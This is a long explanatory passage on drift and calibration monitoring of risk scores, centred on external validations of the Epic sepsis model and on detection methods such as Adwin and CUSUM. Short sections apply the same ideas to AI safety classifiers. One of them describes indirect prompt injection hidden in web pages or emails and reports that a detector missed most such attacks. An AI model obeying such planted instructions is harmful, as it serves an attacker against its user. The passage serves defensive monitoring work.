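The AUC probably stayed stable because better care lowered most patients' risk by a similar proportion and so kept their order the same. When particular features lose their predictive value, ranking gets worse, and the slope and the AUC tend to fall together. *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance* found correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 between the two measures for a model of blood clots in deep veins. Those correlations come from repeatedly resampling the same patients, so they show how closely the measures are tied mathematically but are weak evidence of how often both decline after deployment.

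Acting on a score can also change the relationship between inputs and outcomes that the score depends on. If a sepsis alert leads to early treatment and the patient recovers, the predicted risk turns out to be too high.

A new method of attack has this effect on safety classifiers. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that an AI system will read, so that the system obeys the attacker instead of its user. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the instructions in something like a web page or an email. *Confidently Wrong* tested the larger version of the detector Prompt-Guard-2 on harmful indirect injections. The detector's ECE was 0.062 over all cases, which would pass an ordinary audit, but 0.907 over the attacks alone. If every case in the second calculation was a real attack, the detector gave those cases an average probability of only about 9% of being attacks.

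The second figure is better evidence that the detector missed most of these attacks than that its probabilities were wrong. When true cases are rare, even a calibrated score can have a large error on those cases alone, as happens with a score that gives every input the base rate. The figure is also a real example of the dilution of ECE described earlier. Attackers can cause this kind of drift deliberately.

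### A changed definition of the outcome

The outcome recorded for a patient depends on who looks for it and how they write it down. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) followed models that predict sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, a community hospital and a heart and diabetes center. The data covered about 190,000 stays at one and 181,000 at the other. Most of the researchers worked at the company that built the models. They trained the models on data from earlier years and tested them on data up to 2021.

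No model's AUC changed significantly from year to year. But at the community hospital, the calibration curves for delirium and sepsis moved away from the diagonal at high predicted risks, and the sepsis curve also shifted slightly at the other hospital. The kidney models showed no such shift. To test whether this was only because kidney injury was more common and supplied more data, the researchers artificially reduced the number of patients and the injury rate, but the kidney models still showed no shift.

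The researchers hypothesize, but did not directly test, that the drift depended on how each condition was labeled. The kidney injury labels came from a fixed rule based on laboratory results, while the sepsis and delirium labels came from diagnosis codes that staff entered at discharge. Coding habits change, and recorded delirium had already risen at the heart center during a campaign to recognize and treat it better, so the researchers left out the data from before 2017.

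It is debatable whether the drift mattered in practice. The ECE fluctuated without a clear upward trend, and the net benefit of using the models did not fall significantly. But at the community hospital, the share of stays that triggered a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share with sepsis was 1.7% in both years. Even if every sepsis patient had triggered an alert, the positive predictive value would have dropped from 14% to under 10%. The AUC fell only from 0.963 to 0.955. The researchers suspect that staff were recording more observations per patient, which gave the models more chances to trigger an alert.

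AI developers can change the definition of harm in a day. Anthropic did so when it allowed all users of Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities. Suppose 150 of the 600 harmful requests that the hypothetical misuse classifier flags each day are such searches. Once the developer permits them, only 450 of the 1,000 flags are correct, and a request scored 0.6 has a 45% chance of being harmful. The observed-to-expected ratio drops from 1.00 to 0.79, even though neither the classifier nor the traffic has changed.

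### Changed software and coding

A model can also fail because the format of its inputs changes. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the record software in its intensive care units in 2008. The old system stored heart rate under the number 211, and the new one stored it under 220045. A model trained on the old records would get no value for item 211 and treat the heart rate as missing. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. After the switch, the AUC for predicting death fell by as much as 0.29.

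Retraining each year on all past data didn't quickly repair most of the models, because most of the training data was still in the old format. Experts reduced the largest drop to 0.06 by grouping the 181 measurements into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart rate codes fed the same input.

The news outlet STAT and researchers at MIT used data from the same hospital to investigate sepsis models (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022, *AI Gone Astray*). They had records of about 50,000 intensive care patients from 2008 to 2019. They could not obtain Epic's and Dascena's commercial models, so they built imitations from the published lists of inputs. Dascena's list has age and six vital signs, while Epic's has more than 40 features, including diagnoses and medication orders. The imitations used 24 hours of data to predict whether sepsis would begin in the next six hours.

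The researchers trained each model on patients from 2008 to 2010. They also trained versions without the features that depend on ICD codes, the international codes for diagnoses, because the hospital switched from the ninth to the tenth edition in October 2015. These AUCs are averages for the models with Epic's features.

| Model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
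| Neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Neural network without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

By the last period, the full neural network was barely better than guessing. Removing the codes reduced its decline from 0.20 to 0.05, so the change of edition seems to account for most of the decline. Removing them made no difference to the logistic regression, which declined by 0.08 either way. The codes had also added almost nothing to the neural network's performance when the researchers mixed all the years together for training and testing. It scored 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them. This kind of test, which is common in research, would not have revealed the problem.

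Part of the remaining loss may come from the study's definition of sepsis, which depends partly on when doctors order cultures. Doctors were ordering fewer cultures in the first ten hours of a stay, and the average recorded onset moved from 9 hours to 12. The neural network with Dascena's inputs, mostly vital signs, lost only 0.016.

The experiment by Yang and colleagues measured discrimination rather than calibration and did not account for any retraining a hospital might do. Its results also don't directly describe the commercial models. Outside tests of Epic's real model provide separate evidence.

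Large losses of AUC appear to be less common than losses of calibration. *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) covers 15 clinical studies of how to correct for change over time. Calibration got worse in all 11 studies that measured it, while discrimination, which AUC measures, got worse in only 3 of 12. Those three studies all used data from Beth Israel. The review included only studies that tried to correct for change, so it can't show how often models drift in general.

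Activation probes can have a problem similar to the one with the heart rate code. A probe's weights apply to the activations of one particular model, and if the developer updates that model, the same weights multiply numbers that may now represent something else. Changes in text format can matter too. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), researchers set the threshold of a text-comparison guardrail for AI agents so that it raised no alarm on 192 legitimate replies. After they changed the request templates and the format of the source documents, the guardrail flagged 8% of legitimate replies from one model and 36% from another. They made both changes together, so the experiment doesn't show which was responsible.

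### Models that never fitted, and chance

A deployed model may be badly calibrated because it never suited the place where it is used, rather than because it drifted. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* reports that EuroSCORE II, the 2012 successor to EuroSCORE, underestimated deaths at a Latin American heart surgery center in every year from 2019 to 2025. Overall, 2.5 times as many patients died as it predicted. The ratio showed no significant trend, so the score was a poor fit from the start of the records. A reviewer who looked only at 2025 would have found 2.1 times the expected deaths and could easily have blamed drift.

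The chronic kidney disease model in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) is a more extreme case. Its developers trained it on data in which 62.5% of patients had the disease, and it reached an AUC of 1.00 on 61 test patients. In a hospital database where 23.7% had the disease and 7 of the 24 inputs were not routinely recorded, even the best version had an AUC of 0.579. A base-rate correction could lower the predicted risks, but it would not improve how the model ranks patients, which is what AUC measures.

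An operator needs a baseline measurement from the same site, taken soon after the model goes live, to tell drift from a poor fit that was there from the start. A guard model's benchmark results can't serve as that baseline because the benchmark has a different base rate and mix of cases.

Random variation can also look like drift. At the heart surgery center, the observed-to-expected ratio rose from 1.9 in 2019 to 4.3 in 2022 and fell back to 2.1 in 2025. But only 11 patients died in 2019 and 21 in 2022, and the 95% confidence intervals for those years overlap (1.0 to 3.4 and 2.8 to 6.6). None of the 16 patients in early 2026 died. With the center's average mortality of 7.9%, that would happen by chance about 27% of the time. A company that reviews 100 flags a month has the same problem. If 60% of all flags are correct, monthly counts of 52 and 68 correct flags are both within the normal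 range.

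## What went wrong with the Epic sepsis score

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals have it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But the early symptoms are vague, and doctors often can't tell which infected patients can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care.

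Epic Systems, whose records software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model was a penalized logistic regression. It added up weighted facts from the medical record, and the penalty kept the weights small so that the model would not fit chance patterns in its training data. Every 15 minutes it gave each patient a score from 0 to 100, which Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes as the percent chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. By 2021 the model had 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals, and Epic's own documents listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

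### The Michigan test

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They used 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The AUC was 0.63. Michigan's alert threshold was a score of 6, which was within the range that Epic recommended, and it gave these results:

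| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases (33% sensitivity). Its positive predictive value was 12%. Flagging 18% of stays at random would have caught 18% of the cases, so the score was only modestly better than chance.

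Most of the 843 sepsis patients the score flagged were already getting treatment. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so about one alert in 38 was for a patient the staff might have overlooked. The study can't show how many of those 183 an alert would have helped.

The score was also poorly calibrated. A score above 6 was supposed to mean that a patient had more than a 6% chance of developing sepsis within six hours. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that staff who re-examined a patient every time the score exceeded 6 would have needed 109 evaluations to find one who developed sepsis in the next four hours, a rate of 0.9%. The shorter window can't account for so large a gap, so the score must have greatly overstated the short-term risk.

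Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company called the researchers' setup hypothetical and said hospitals need to tune the model before using it. It argued that a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses should use a higher one. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

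The last point is fair, because the purpose of an alert is to find patients the staff have overlooked. The argument about thresholds is weaker, because a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but raised the share of missed cases above the existing 67%. Changing the threshold also doesn't affect the AUC, which was far below Epic's own figure.

Epic has also credited the score with helping to save thousands of lives. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests any improvement in outcomes. Cull and colleagues found that the odds of dying in the hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital system introduced alerts based on the score. But they identified sepsis patients from billing codes, and staff who look harder for sepsis also record more mild cases. This lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if no more patients survive.

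### The dispute over what counts as sepsis

Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab tests. Singh objected that billing practices vary between hospitals, and that a model built this way learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognize, at the time they recognize it, although clinicians also miss cases.

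The Michigan researchers instead counted patients as having sepsis if they met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if they had a diagnosis code for sepsis plus signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of one another. Cull and colleagues, who used diagnosis codes, found an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. They also studied different patients, so the comparison does not prove that the definition caused the difference in AUC.

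Dutta and colleagues removed that uncertainty by applying three definitions to the same scores. They tested the second version of Epic's model, released in 2022, on 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham in 2024.

| Definition | Main use | Share with sepsis | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model building | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| SEP-1 | Quality reports to Medicare | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.07 |
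| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.06 |

A hospital could therefore report an AUC of 0.85 or 0.94 for the same model and patients, depending on the definition it chose. Epic's figures and Michigan's differed by more than that, so the definition may explain part of the difference but probably not all.

Sepsis was so rare that a score of zero for every patient would have had a lower ECE (0.029 under Sepsis-3) than Epic's score, so the small calibration errors do not show that the score worked well. The scores from Epic's second version are not meant to be probabilities, and a doctor who reads a score of 60 as a 60% risk will overestimate the danger.

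The time of sepsis onset is as debatable as the diagnosis. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before onset as defined by Sepsis-3. A model that alerts four hours before Sepsis-3 onset would therefore alert three hours after the average time these clinicians chose.

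### The alert surge of 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients in American hospitals within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the first version of the score across four health systems, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. They lined up the hospitals by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

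| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first and fifth rows, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained that the model alerted too often. The hospital switched off the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

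The table suggests that the surge had two stages. At first, hospitals canceled elective surgery, and the wards had fewer relatively healthy patients. If none of the patients who left had been triggering alerts, there would still have been 921 alerts in the week beginning on day 14, but among only 6,861 patients, a share of 13%. The actual share was 15%, so the departures could account for most of the increase up to then. Over the next three weeks, the number of patients barely changed but alerts rose by another 44%, so the patients who remained, or those who replaced them, must have been triggering more alerts.

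The second stage could mean that these patients were sicker and the alerts were right, or that the relation between the inputs and sepsis had changed. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* gives the example of fever, which became a different kind of evidence for bacterial sepsis during the pandemic because many patients had a fever from a virus. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their counts cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations. They add that even correct alerts might have been of limited use, since hospitals had designed their responses around bacterial sepsis.

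Michigan resumed using the first version of the model for alerts before moving to the second in November 2024.

### Learning from the doctors' suspicions

A score can look accurate because its inputs reflect what doctors already think. When a doctor suspects sepsis, she orders a blood culture and perhaps antibiotics, and a model that uses the patient's record can raise the score in response to those orders. If the patient does have sepsis, the high score counts as a success in a test, even though the doctor learned nothing from it. Machine-learning researchers call this leakage, meaning that the model gets information in the test that would not be available, or not be useful, when someone needs the prediction.

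Kamran and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on about 77,000 hospital stays at Michigan, nearly 5% of which involved sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* summarizes the results. The AUC was 0.87 when the researchers used predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they used only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

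Dutta and colleagues report an even worse result, an AUC of 0.47, when Kamran and colleagues applied a stricter cutoff and kept only predictions from before treatment began. The model was therefore slightly worse than guessing during the only period when a correct alert could have given staff new information.

The leak probably came from the model's design. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists the use of antibiotics as a predictor among the likely reasons for the first version's poor performance. Epic's definition of onset would have made the problem worse by training the model to predict that sepsis would begin when a clinician acted.

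The score also performed poorly in two emergency departments in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim et al., 2024) examined 145,885 visits there in 2023, of which 7,183 triggered an alert. Of the patients with alerts, 2,253 had sepsis at some point during their stay, a positive predictive value of 31%. But the model was supposed to predict sepsis within the six hours after an alert, and only 550 patients developed it in that window, which lowers the positive predictive value to 7.6%. In half of the 2,253 cases, sepsis had begun before the alert appeared, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

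### One score in many hospitals

Michigan's poor result was typical. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results for the first version from 11 tests covering 922,754 patients. The pooled AUC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). None of the 11 tests reached 0.76, the lower end of Epic's range.

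Nine of those tests came from a single network of hospitals, where AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 over the same period, January 2020 to June 2022. The model did little better than guessing in the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, but reached 0.72 in the two with the least sepsis, under 5%. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

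The pandemic may have lowered all nine figures, but it can't easily explain why hospitals in the same network differed so much. Patel and colleagues recommend that every hospital run a model silently, without showing anyone its scores, before using it. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models and that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients.

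The second version is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds together many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of earlier ones. Hospitals can train it further on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the first version. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 visits at four health systems, each of which had trained its own copy of the second. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the second had a higher AUC at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers looked for the cutoff score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

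| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score giving 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, possibly far fewer. Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. Local training improved the ranking of patients but did not make scores comparable between hospitals, so each hospital still has to find its own threshold.

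The sensitivity of 60% is also inflated, because the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before the new model could score them. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. The excluded patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses would reduce the sensitivity there from 60% to 42%.

The second version appears to depend much less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues used only predictions from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Doctors often measure blood lactate when they suspect sepsis because it rises when organs get too little oxygen. The evidence from Mass General Brigham is more mixed. Removing predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUC under the Sepsis-3 definition, but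 removing those made after the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75.

The definition of sepsis leaves some doubt about all these results. The researchers applied Sepsis-3 in a way that counted only patients who got both a culture and antibiotics, so a patient with untreated sepsis did not count as a miss. The four health systems were also using the new alerts during the study, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that the definition requires.

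### Counting patients or counting predictions

The model scores a patient every 15 minutes, so a five-day stay produces 480 scores. A researcher can evaluate the model on each score separately or on each patient's whole stay, and the choice can determine whether the model looks good.

Suppose a patient triggers an alert every morning for five days and develops sepsis on the fifth afternoon. This counts as one success in a patient-level analysis, but as one success and four false alarms in a prediction-level analysis with an eight-hour horizon. The second count is closer to what the nurses experienced.

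*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine's three Boston-area hospitals. The study ran the second version silently, without local training, with a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

| | AUC | Positive predictive value | False alerts per true alert |
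|---|---|---|---|
| Per patient | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Per prediction | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |

For the patient-level figures, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never had sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay. This method ignores any false alarms that a sepsis patient triggered earlier. The figures also look better because most patients without sepsis had little time to trigger a false alarm. Their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis.

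For the prediction-level figures, the researchers took the highest score from the previous two hours at each hour of the stay and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. They calculated an AUC for each hour and averaged the results. A model therefore could not raise its average AUC just by giving higher scores soon after arrival, when sepsis is more common and 72% of the cases at Tufts occurred.

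The gap between the per-visit and per-prediction AUC was smaller at other hospitals. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC was 0.89 per visit and 0.84 per prediction with the same eight-hour horizon. At the four health systems, which used a four-hour horizon, the per-prediction AUC was 0.03 to 0.07 lower. Unlike Tufts, those hospitals had trained the model locally. The hour-by-hour averaging may be another reason the Tufts result was so low. The positive predictive value was poor everywhere, though. At the four health systems, 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold preceded sepsis within four hours.

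Hospitals often reduce alerts by muting them for some hours after one appears. Wong and colleagues recommend this, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the prediction-level AUC fell to 0.53. They suspect that early false alarms muted later alerts that would have been correct. The same model can therefore perform differently in two hospitals that differ only in an alert software setting.

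### Which of the failures were drift

Of all these problems, only the alert surge of 2020 was clearly drift. The others would have been there on the first day.

| Problem | Drift? | What monitoring over time would have shown | What a local test before launch would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert surge during COVID-19 | Yes | More alerts within two to three weeks | Nothing |
| Poor fit to the hospital | No | Steady but poor accuracy | Poor accuracy |
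| Leak of doctors' suspicions | No | Nothing | The leak, if the test stopped at the first order |
| Disputed definition of sepsis | No | Nothing, unless staff changed how they recorded it | Different results for each definition |
| Counting by patient | No | Nothing | The real number of false alerts, if the test counted each one |

Drift is an unlikely explanation for the AUC of 0.63 at Michigan. The data came from the first two years after the model's release and ended before the pandemic. Yang and colleagues' imitations of Epic's model did lose accuracy, but over about a decade. Epic's actual first version, with weights that never changed, still reached 0.84 in one of the four health systems in 2023 or later. A model that had simply gone out of date would probably not do so well there.

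A chart of monthly accuracy at Michigan would probably have been flat, which looks reassuring without an outside standard for comparison. A short silent trial would have been more informative. The hospital had about 240 sepsis cases a month, so it could have collected the 200 needed for a calibration curve in under four weeks. With 200 cases, the 95% confidence interval around an AUC of 0.63 would have run from roughly 0.59 to 0.67, which rules out Epic's figures.

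But the trial would have revealed these problems only if the hospital had designed it well. If the hospital had used every score from each stay, it would have found an AUC near 0.87 and concluded that the model was even better than Epic had said. It needed to discard the scores that came after a doctor had begun to act in order to find the leak, and to count alerts as nurses would receive them in order to find the alert burden. It also had to define sepsis beforehand, because data can't determine which definition to use.

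By contrast, no trial in 2019 could have revealed the 2020 surge in alerts, but counting the alerts would have, even if no one knew which patients had sepsis. Nurses at Michigan noticed the surge themselves.

There is still little evidence of drift in the second version. Dutta and colleagues checked its ranking accuracy every week for five and a half months and found no decline. They did not report a weekly check of calibration, which can drift without any loss of ranking accuracy.

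## Detecting drift when outcomes are known

A hospital that predicts death within 30 days of surgery learns a month later what happened to almost every patient. Operators of safety classifiers rarely get such complete outcomes, but most methods for detecting drift assume them, so this section also assumes that the true status of every case eventually becomes known.

Large drift is easy to detect when outcomes are known. In the earlier hypothetical example of a misuse classifier, the excess of 300 harmful requests a day would be about 16 times its standard error (the typical size of chance variation) on the first day. Drift is harder to detect when there are few true cases, the change is small or someone checks every week.

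### Testing on later data

Researchers often test a model by splitting their records at random, training on one part and testing on the other. Both parts then contain the same mix of years, so the model has already trained on the new diagnosis codes and treatments that appear in the test. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the model would have done when they were introduced. The neural network that Yang and colleagues built with Epic's inputs did well in such a test but was barely better than guessing on later patients.

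Temporal validation means testing a model on data from a later period than the data it was built on. The analyst picks a cutoff date, chooses the inputs, weights and threshold using only earlier records, then measures the frozen model's performance on each later period. The baseline is its performance on a random share of the earlier records that was kept out of training.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, used this design on 1,739,666 operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained three random forests on operations from 2013 to predict death, pneumonia and unplanned readmission within 30 days, and kept 20% of that year's cases for the baseline. They then measured the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023. Calibration and accuracy got worse for all three. The readmission model changed most, as the share of patients readmitted fell from 9.3% to 7.3%.

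Each quarter had about 40,000 operations, with about 3,400 readmissions and 390 deaths. The standard error of the observed-to-expected ratio is therefore roughly 2% for readmissions and 5% for deaths, so a 5% change in mortality would be hard to distinguish from chance in a single quarter.

An analyst can calculate the ratio over a rolling window of the most recent cases instead of by calendar quarter. According to *The Window Dilemma* (2026), small windows react faster and large ones are more stable. Suppose a score predicts 100 true cases a month, most of them at low risk, and the real number rises to 130. After a month at the higher rate, a one-month window shows an excess of three standard errors. A one-week window reacts sooner, but it has 25 expected cases, so the excess is 1.5 standard errors, which happens by chance fairly often. A one-year window still contains 11 good months after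 the first bad month, so its excess is below one standard error. It reaches three about three and a half months after the rise began.

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* updated its COVID-19 models on the latest 2,000 patients, a compromise based partly on formulas for how much data a logistic regression needs.

### A detector that sets its own window

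The best window length depends on how fast the drift is, which nobody knows in advance. In 2020 Sharon Davis and colleagues at Vanderbilt University published a detector that adjusts the length while running. As outcomes become available, it compares them with the predictions and selects data for updating the model, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020).

The detector updates a calibration curve slightly after each new outcome. The simplest form of the curve is Cox's regression, logit(q) = a + b · logit(p), where q is the estimated true risk of a patient whose predicted risk is p.

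When the outcome y arrives, stochastic gradient descent, a method that learns from one case at a time, changes the two numbers:

a ← a + η(y − q)
b ← b + η(y − q) · logit(p)

Here η is a small step size. Suppose it is 0.01 and the curve starts on the diagonal, with a = 0 and b = 1. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% who dies raises a by 0.009, and one who survives lowers it by 0.001. If one in ten such patients dies, these steps cancel and the curve stays where it is. If two in ten die, the curve moves up. Davis and colleagues used the Adam algorithm to adjust the step size as data accumulate.

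For each case, the detector then records the gap between the prediction and the curve. A single outcome is very noisy because it is either 0 or 1, but the gap changes smoothly because the curve reflects many recent cases. With small steps, the curve adjusts slowly and the alarm comes late, while with large steps it follows random variation in the outcomes. Choosing the step size therefore involves the same trade-off as choosing a window length.

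The Adwin (adaptive windowing) algorithm keeps a window of recent gaps and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part at different points. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the gaps are stable and shrinks after a sudden change. The difference required gets smaller as both parts get larger, so a longer window makes small drifts easier to detect. Davis and colleagues use a one-sided version that raises an alarm only when the gaps increase.

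The detector returns the cases left in the window as suggested data for updating the model. In the 2020 simulations, these windows contained mostly cases from after the drift began.

Davis and colleagues ran the detector on the three surgical models and recalibrated a model when an alarm warranted it. From 2014 to 2023, they recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Recalibration kept the calibration of the mortality and pneumonia models stable and restored that of the readmission model. Four of the 12 recalibrations came in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted the rates of all three outcomes.

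Another four came in 2014, the first year after training, and some of these may have corrected a poor initial fit rather than drift. The pneumonia model, for example, already had an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 0.99) on the held-out cases from 2013. Nobody knows when drift began in these hospitals, so the study can't show how many alarms were late or false.

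### Control charts

Factories have long used control charts, which plot a running measure of a process and raise an alarm when the measure crosses a limit. E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954. Steiner and colleagues adapted it to surgery in 2000, adjusting for how sick each patient was.

For a risk score, the simplest version adds up each observed outcome minus its predicted risk, Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ). If the predicted risk is 1%, a true case adds 0.99 and a non-case subtracts 0.01. If the score is calibrated, the sum stays near zero, with a variance of Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

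Suppose reviewers check 10,000 cases, each with a predicted risk of 1%, and find 130 true cases instead of the expected 100. The excess is 30 cases. The variance is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 99, so the standard error is 9.95 and the excess is about three standard errors. A calibrated score would produce at least 130 true cases about 0.2% of the time.

A plain sum has a long memory. If the score had overestimated risk for a year and the sum had fallen to −50, the new excess of 30 would only bring it back to −20. The CUSUM avoids this by never going below zero:

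Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

The amount W added for each case measures how much better the outcome fits a specific kind of drift than it fits calibration. If the analyst wants to detect a change that multiplies the odds by δ, then

W = y · ln(δ) − ln(1 − p + δp)

With δ = 2 and a predicted risk of 1%, each true case adds 0.68 and each non-case subtracts 0.01. The chart tends to fall while the score is calibrated and to rise if the odds have doubled.

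*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) extends this chart to detect predictions that have become too extreme or not extreme enough, as well as too high or too low. It sets the limit by simulation so that a calibrated score has the same small chance of a false alarm at every step. With that chance at 0.5%, calibrated scores ran for an average of 205 to 234 steps before a false alarm, close to the theoretical 200. Doubling or halving the odds or the log-odds shortened the average run to 14 to 43 steps.

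Those detection times are too optimistic for rare outcomes, because the simulated predictions were spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the odds double, a case with a predicted risk of 1% provides on average about a tenth as much evidence as a case in the simulation. A case with a predicted risk of 0.07%, the hypothetical misuse classifier's base rate, provides less than a hundredth as much.

Franck and colleagues also tested the chart on a neural network that distinguishes vehicles from animals in photographs. They trained and recalibrated the network without any pictures of planes or birds. The chart raised no alarm during 8,000 pictures of familiar kinds, then raised one after 47 pictures of planes and birds. The change was unusually abrupt, since every picture after the first 8,000 was of a new kind. The lack of earlier alarms is also only weak evidence that the chart avoids false alarms,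 because the researchers appear to have recalibrated the network on the same pictures they then monitored.

The 2020 detector can monitor models other than logistic regression, although it has been described as working only for logistic regression models. It uses logistic regression to describe the calibration curve, not the model being monitored, and the surgical models were random forests. Both methods need only predictions and outcomes, so an operator could use either on a classifier whose internal workings are secret.

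### Why weekly checks cause false alarms

An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is run once. If an analyst runs it every week for a year on that week's new cases, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%. Testing all the data collected so far each week gives a lower chance, about one in three after a year, because successive tests share most of their cases. In both cases, the chance approaches 100% if the checks continue indefinitely.

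The 130 true cases in the example are strong evidence of drift if they came from a single planned check. But if 130 was the highest count in 52 separate weekly checks of 10,000 cases each, even a calibrated score would produce a count at least that high in about one year in ten.

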